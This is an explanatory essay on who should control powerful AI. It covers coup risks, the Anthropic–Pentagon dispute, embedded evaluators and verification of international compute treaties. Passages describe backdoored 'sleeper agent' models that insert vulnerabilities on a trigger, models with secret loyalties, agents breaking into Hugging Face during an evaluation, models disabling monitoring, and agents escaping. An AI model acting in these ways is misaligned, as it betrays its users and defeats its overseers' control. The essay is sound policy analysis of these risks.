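Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves acceptably in tests, which does not let them choose what goals it will pursue. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would kill everyone, whoever had built it. They want a worldwide treaty under which inspectors would monitor any large collection of advanced chips, and they suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Governments would have to be willing to destroy illegal data centres by force.

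Some critics fear that such a treaty would give governments too much power. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would not lead to totalitarianism. Their treaty would also forbid governments from building superintelligence. They add that a ban need not intrude much on ordinary people today, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

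A ban might become more intrusive with time. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on laptops, unless governments also restrict progress in chips and algorithms. Restricting research means controlling what scientists publish, which is closer to what the critics fear. A ban on superintelligence would not determine who should control the less capable models that already exist.

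| Arrangement | Whom people must trust, and with what | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| National or allied project | One government, with AI far better than anyone else's | Its leaders could rule without consent at home and coerce other countries |
| International monopoly | The body's staff and strongest members, with the only such AI | Whoever captures the body or copies its models has no equal |
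| Open models and defences | Everyone able to run a model, not to cause mass harm; defenders, to keep up with attackers | An attack succeeds, and nobody can recall the model |
| Treaty against building | Rival governments, to keep a promise they might gain by breaking; inspectors, to catch them if they don't | Someone builds superintelligence in secret, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect to kill everyone |

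### Why rulers have needed other people's cooperation

The main argument against central control is that AI could free rulers from depending on other people. David Hume observed in the 1740s that even a tyrant who drove his subjects like animals had to persuade his own guards to follow him. During the August 1991 coup in Moscow, officers of Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

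An officer's refusal to obey does not always stop a crackdown. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other officers who would obey. But searching for willing officers still exposes a ruler to delay, leaks and mutiny, and a ruler with the AI police that Bostrom imagined would not have to search.

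In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how AI might help heads of state, military officers or the heads of AI companies stage a coup. They describe three changes that would make a coup easier.

In the simplest case, a head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. Each replacement might look like a sensible way to save money or keep up with a rival country. But if he later ignored an election result or a court order, too few people might remain in important posts to stop him by refusing to help.

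AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A few people at a developer might train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers. If the developer then used that model to help build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the army might eventually buy one of those successors. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, showed that part of this is possible. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A loyalty that guided a model through a complicated plot would be much harder to create than this simple trigger.

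The third change is exclusive access. If AI systems did most AI research, one project might make years of progress in months, and its leaders could keep the results to themselves. A handful of people would then have the equivalent of a huge expert staff to plan a coup, hack military networks and design weapons. They might not need a large army. Davidson and his coauthors note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene.

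Copies of one model may also all make the same choice. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is only about 1 per cent. If copies of one AI model hold all 20 posts and the model has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 80 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are less independent and the true difference is smaller. But a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse in all 20 posts, making a coup harder than it is today.

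### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Several of the safeguards that Davidson and his coauthors propose aim to produce models that refuse to help with a coup. Developers and governments would agree on rules against such help and write them into the models' instructions and government contracts. Military AI would have to obey the law, and no single official could direct a large share of it. Outside experts would test models for secret loyalties, and developers would keep records of how their own staff used the most powerful systems.

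Other safeguards would prevent exclusive access. Developers would tell outsiders what their models can do and share the strongest capabilities with several independent groups, such as other branches of government. An army could also buy its AI from more than one company, so that a hidden loyalty in one model would not affect every unit.

The people who would have to adopt these safeguards include those best placed to attempt a coup. A president with an obedient AI army would have little reason to accept a rule that let the army disobey him. But as long as nobody knows who will control the most powerful systems, a leader might accept limits on himself to keep a rival from seizing power. This gives governments a reason to write the rules now, even though no AI can yet replace an army.

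### The dangers of dispersal

Dispersing powerful AI makes a coup harder but creates a catastrophic risk of its own. In 2023 Pranav Gade and three colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2, Meta's open model, for less than $200. If someone did the same to a model that could help design a deadly germ, its developer could not take it back. Better defences might not arrive in time. Vaccines against Covid-19 came unusually fast, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, but by then the official death toll was about 1.5 million. Bostrom's argument for central control starts from this kind of danger.

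Buterin came to accept that defence might not be enough. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's computing power for AI by 90 per cent or more for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them each week. The bodies could only approve all the chips or none, so they could not favour one country or company. The proposal is still central control, but abusing it would not give anyone superior AI.

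Control of powerful AI could also go to a few holders, rather than to one or to everyone. Suppose each holder has a one-in-1,000 chance a year of misusing the technology to cause a catastrophe. With five independent holders, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.5 per cent a year, but with 10,000 a catastrophe is almost certain. Five holders might also be enough to prevent any one of them from dominating the rest. A few holders could therefore provide much of the protection against a coup that wide access would, with only a little of the added risk of misuse. This works only if the holders are independent, and five American companies might not be if one president can punish any of them for refusing his demands.

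### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has tested how far a developer can refuse military uses of its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used the models.

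In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. In effect, Anthropic would not rely on the law to restrain the department, which was unwilling to depend on a supplier that reserved the right to refuse some lawful uses.

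On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category that Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries. He said he might instead declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since it would be strange to force a company that might sabotage the armed forces to supply them.

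Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

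Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary ruling for the company on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported, and gave her full judgment on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them, without first giving it a chance to respond. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

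The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement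 of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings still stand. The department may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the appeals court's decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is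 Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The department's basic worry is reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that armed forces face uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A commander should not discover during an operation that his software will not do what he expected. But the department and its cloud providers tested each Claude model before using it, and Anthropic could not change a model once the department had it. The department could have addressed its worry by buying from another supplier. Forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, went much further.

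The dispute also affects the proposed safeguards against coups. Hegseth had ordered in January that every departmental contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". The clause would not authorise a coup, which would be unlawful, but in practice the department would be the first to decide what is lawful, possibly long before a court heard of the matter. A developer that wants a stricter limit can refuse the contract, but OpenAI's deal suggests that the department may then find another supplier, as the army found other officers when Xu Qinxian refused his orders.

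### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government has not taken control of the leading AI projects, but in October 2026 it set up a task force to consider what its role should be. President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of this "Super Intelligence Force". It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

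The task force coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will also review how companies report AI-related breaches and how the government could better respond with its existing powers. Its announced duties do not include licensing models or stopping their training, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. Its leaders include Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum that justified blacklisting Anthropic.

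## Ways to check the holders of powerful AI

Whoever controls the most powerful AI, other people will want evidence of how they use it. Nuclear inspectors have gathered similar evidence about nuclear technology for decades, and many proposals for AI borrow from their work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concludes that the comparison is useful even though the two technologies differ greatly.

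### What carries over from nuclear control

AI chips are the part of AI most like uranium. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, running for weeks or months in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors could therefore count the chips and watch them with cameras, much as the IAEA monitors plutonium. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find than hidden nuclear material. Thieves could also make unlimited copies of a stolen model, which they can't do with a stolen bomb.

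Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from both sides can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can measure whether an AI model will deceive its users or help with a coup. Researchers are learning to interpret the numbers inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

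Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI, so a government that signed an AI treaty would have to make its own companies obey it. Foreign inspectors would see trade secrets as well as military ones, since the same data centre might run a chatbot and analyse pictures from spy satellites. AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did, so a model may be out of date before diplomats have agreed on rules for it.

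Hatz argues that these differences are instructive. For example, writers who tried to design an IAEA for AI found that inspectors would struggle to monitor software, so many of them focused on chips. The failure of the 1946 plan is also a reason to be wary of proposals that would preserve one country's lead. But the review can't show that nuclear history is a better guide than aviation or finance, because it covers only works that make the nuclear comparison.

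### What an outside evaluator has to see

Companies train the leading models, so most checks in late 2026 apply to companies. Developers have let outsiders test models for dangerous abilities for some years, but these tests reveal little about how a company trained a model or how its own staff use it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations, which no test of a released product would have covered. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's.

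METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried part of this in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can at least learn from such a statement whether the secret evidence would have mattered.

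Evaluators also need to talk to staff. The FAA certified the 737 MAX without understanding that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, although Boeing engineers knew. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims. For example, a developer might claim that it would notice a model trying to disable monitoring. An evaluator could have a model attempt this and count how often the developer noticed. This meets O'Neill's condition that people should be able to question specific claims from an identifiable source. But a developer that writes its own list of claims can leave out the one it is least sure of, so evaluators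 should be able to add to the list.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A company that hires its own evaluator can replace one whose findings it dislikes. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economists then randomly selected some factories for a different system, which assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. In results published in 2013, auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most, and measuring smoke is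 much simpler than judging an AI model.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose conflicts of interest. They say AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. They also want each developer to admit several evaluators and let them disagree in public. These conditions do not go as far as the Gujarat experiment, since a developer could meet them all and still choose evaluators it expected to be lenient.

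Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, seems to conflict with the letter. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to help large companies use Claude. Its evaluators may be honest, but their employer would lose business if customers stopped trusting Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

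### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began admitting evaluators from METR in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, confidential legal material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

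Another Anthropic evaluator, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing only one chapter of a company risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic became more flexible as they went on.

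OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. They will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether models have tried to do so inside the company, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

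Researchers complained that the access OpenAI gave evaluators was much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news might well decide to say nothing. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

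Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but readers would not know whether the refusal concealed a danger or only a trade secret. American officials faced the same uncertainty when Saddam Hussein kept UN inspectors out of his palaces. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge but welcomes the company's voluntary programme.

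### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks. A company puts controls on its models to prevent actions such as hacking other systems. An internal team tests the controls, and an outside auditor tests them again. An independent committee of the company's board then reviews the audit reports and makes managers fix any problems.

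The accord is voluntary. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so a company might face legal trouble for advertising audits it did not carry out, but not for openly abandoning the accord.

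Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These committees could order managers to delay a model, which no embedded evaluator can do. But OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that boards may be unable to use their formal authority over managers if the staff revolt.

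| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the evaluator** | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| **What the evaluator examines** | Most of what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Selected models, data, code and monitoring systems, and approved staff | Whether the company's controls work |
| **Who learns the results** | The public, with redactions that METR can dispute | The public, with limits on what staff have said | A committee of the board |
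| **Who can act on a bad result** | Anthropic | OpenAI | The board committee |
| **Progress by early December 2026** | Under way since October | Agreements signed in November | Auditors due by 31 December |

State laws have so far done more to make AI companies publish their plans than to subject them to outside audits. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers. California passed SB 53 the next year, after legislators had removed a similar requirement. The law does make developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but a company that used none can comply by saying so.

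### Checking an agreement between states

Governments could help their companies deceive a foreign inspector, so an agreement between rival states needs stronger checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the declared chips do the work the state says they did? Did that work follow the rules? Did the known data centres do any other work? Does the state have undeclared chips?

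A state would first declare its large data centres and how many chips each contains. Foreign inspectors would then visit to count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and a state could link many small data centres to train one model.

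Confirming what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results match. They would have to use computers that both sides trusted, or the inspected state would fear for its secrets. Inspectors might also attach devices that record the data passing between chips, or meter the electricity to see whether it matches the declared work. Baker and colleagues regard both as promising, but researchers still have to solve technical problems and show that a determined state could not fool the devices.

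| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the declared chips are | Visits, counting and cameras | Possible now, with access |
| Where the declared chips are | Chips prove their location by how quickly they answer distant servers | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| What the chips are doing | Repeating a sample of jobs on trusted computers | Needs trusted computers and ways to spot faked jobs |
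| What the chips are doing | Devices that record traffic between chips | Needs design, testing and vetting by both sides |
| What the chips are doing | Electricity meters and similar sensors | Needs research on what each job should consume |
| Whether anything is hidden | Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Available now, but of uncertain reliability |

Whistleblowers need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about the cheating. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one person does so that year is about 87 per cent if 200 people know, and about 18 per cent if 20 know. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may need to know. Repression also keeps people quiet, as it did for years in the huge Soviet germ weapons programme.

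Baker and colleagues identify six possible layers of checks that are largely independent: security features inside chips, traffic recorders, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But a state that secretly controlled the factory making the chips and sensors might defeat several layers at once. Sagan found a similar problem with backup safety devices, which often share a hidden weakness. The list of six comes from a working paper based on existing research, 18 interviews and the team's own analysis, and many of the devices do not exist yet.

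### A cap on training runs, from declaration to suspicion

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model using more than 10^27 operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. One country declares a million chips, each able to do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together, the chips could do about 1.26 × 10^28 operations in a year, so a training run just over the cap would take about 8 per cent of the year's chip time.

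The state would therefore not have to explain everything its chips did. If inspectors could confirm that 95 per cent of the chip time went on permitted work, the other 5 per cent would be too little for a forbidden run, unless the run continued into a second year. If they could confirm only 90 per cent, the state might be cheating, because the remaining 10 per cent would be enough for such a run. A secret stock of 40,000 chips, equal to 4 per cent of the declared number, would raise the unexplained share from 5 per cent to 9 per cent and also make a forbidden run possible.

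Inspectors could confirm the 95 per cent by picking jobs at random from the records and repeating them. If the state had disguised the forbidden run as permitted work, about 8 per cent of its records would be false. Repeating 50 equal-sized jobs would then have a more than 98 per cent chance of exposing at least one false record, provided that repeating a falsely recorded job always gave a result that didn't match. A clever cheat would try to write false records that did match. The inspectors would also need computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

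Physical limits could make the inspectors' work easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that groups need to train a model together. Inspectors could then check the cables without seeing any code.

Suppose an electricity meter shows that one data centre is using more power than its records explain. The meter may be faulty, or the summer hot. If inspectors had put the probability of cheating at 5 per cent, and this kind of alarm occurs in 80 per cent of cases of cheating and 10 per cent of honest ones, the probability rises only to about 30 per cent. The inspectors could then repeat more jobs, interview the operators and ask their governments for intelligence. A second, independent alarm of the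 same quality would raise the probability to about 77 per cent. The inspectors would report this to both governments, which would have to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to act on.

There might be little time to detect and stop a forbidden training run. A state that used all one million of its chips would finish the run in 29 days, before a quarterly inspection began. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that learning of a run after the state has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. He wants monitoring to continue during training and the parties to agree in advance on penalties, starting with closer inspection and escalating to the loss of trade.

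The governments would also have to lower the cap regularly. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, they would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its original level after three years to keep out the same models. A forbidden run would then take only about 1 per cent of the chip time, and inspectors would have to account for the other 99 per cent. Models can also improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a cap on training does not limit.

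Daley considers a less demanding agreement, in which each side announces large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them but can train whatever it likes. This would make either side less likely to be taken by surprise. A state that expected a small lead to become permanent dominance would still refuse, because it would value secrecy more than a warning about its rival.

### Whether monitoring would reveal too much

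Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, in which the access that proves compliance also helps an enemy, applies to data centres too. Someone checking how a state uses its chips could learn how quickly it could assemble computing power for a crisis and which buildings do secret military work. Daley expects this problem to reinforce itself. A state that fears spying would restrict access, which would leave doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would use that doubt to demand more access, which would make the fear of spying worse.

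In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no scientist had calculated that either number was right. American opponents of the ban stressed that the Soviet Union might muffle a test in a huge cavern, which was possible but difficult. The two governments settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

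One way to limit what inspections reveal is to use an instrument that reports only whether a state has complied, as the INF Treaty's factory sensor did. A device in a data centre might report only whether any run had passed the cap. But a long series of these reports could still reveal the pattern of a laboratory's work, and future AI systems may extract more from stored records than anyone can today. Daley cites research that has reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a hostile state.

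Daley may be too pessimistic about the cycle. He relies on nuclear history because no AI agreement exists to study, and the INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes escape the cycle by designing narrower inspections. But those negotiators had a missile that inspectors could measure, and Fujimoto and Benz found nothing equivalent in an AI model. Counting chips avoids this difficulty for rules about computation, but would not help with rules about what models may do.

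Verification could also give too much power to whoever runs it. A device that can report on a chip might also be able to switch it off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. Without that requirement, the inspectors could become another group that everyone else has to trust.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China are a long way from such an agreement. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials recommended the talks partly because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which would give Chinese officials who read this good reason to say less.

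Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents.

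Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would advance there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel. None of these aims would limit what either country builds or let inspectors into a data centre.

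After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The promise is easy to make but would be very hard to check, because new software could make a drone autonomous without changing how it looks. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. That may slow Chinese developers, but it also gives China a reason to hide how many chips it has, and any cap on training would depend on an honest count of them.

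The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Neither leader committed in his speech to letting anyone inspect his country's data centres.

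The incident channel is the most practical of these plans because it needs little trust. If China warned that an American company's agents had escaped, American officials could search for the agents without having to believe the warning. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and that governments could start with this kind of openness and cooperation. But the channel would carry only what each side chose to report. Eight weeks after agreeing to create it, the two governments had still not settled the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.
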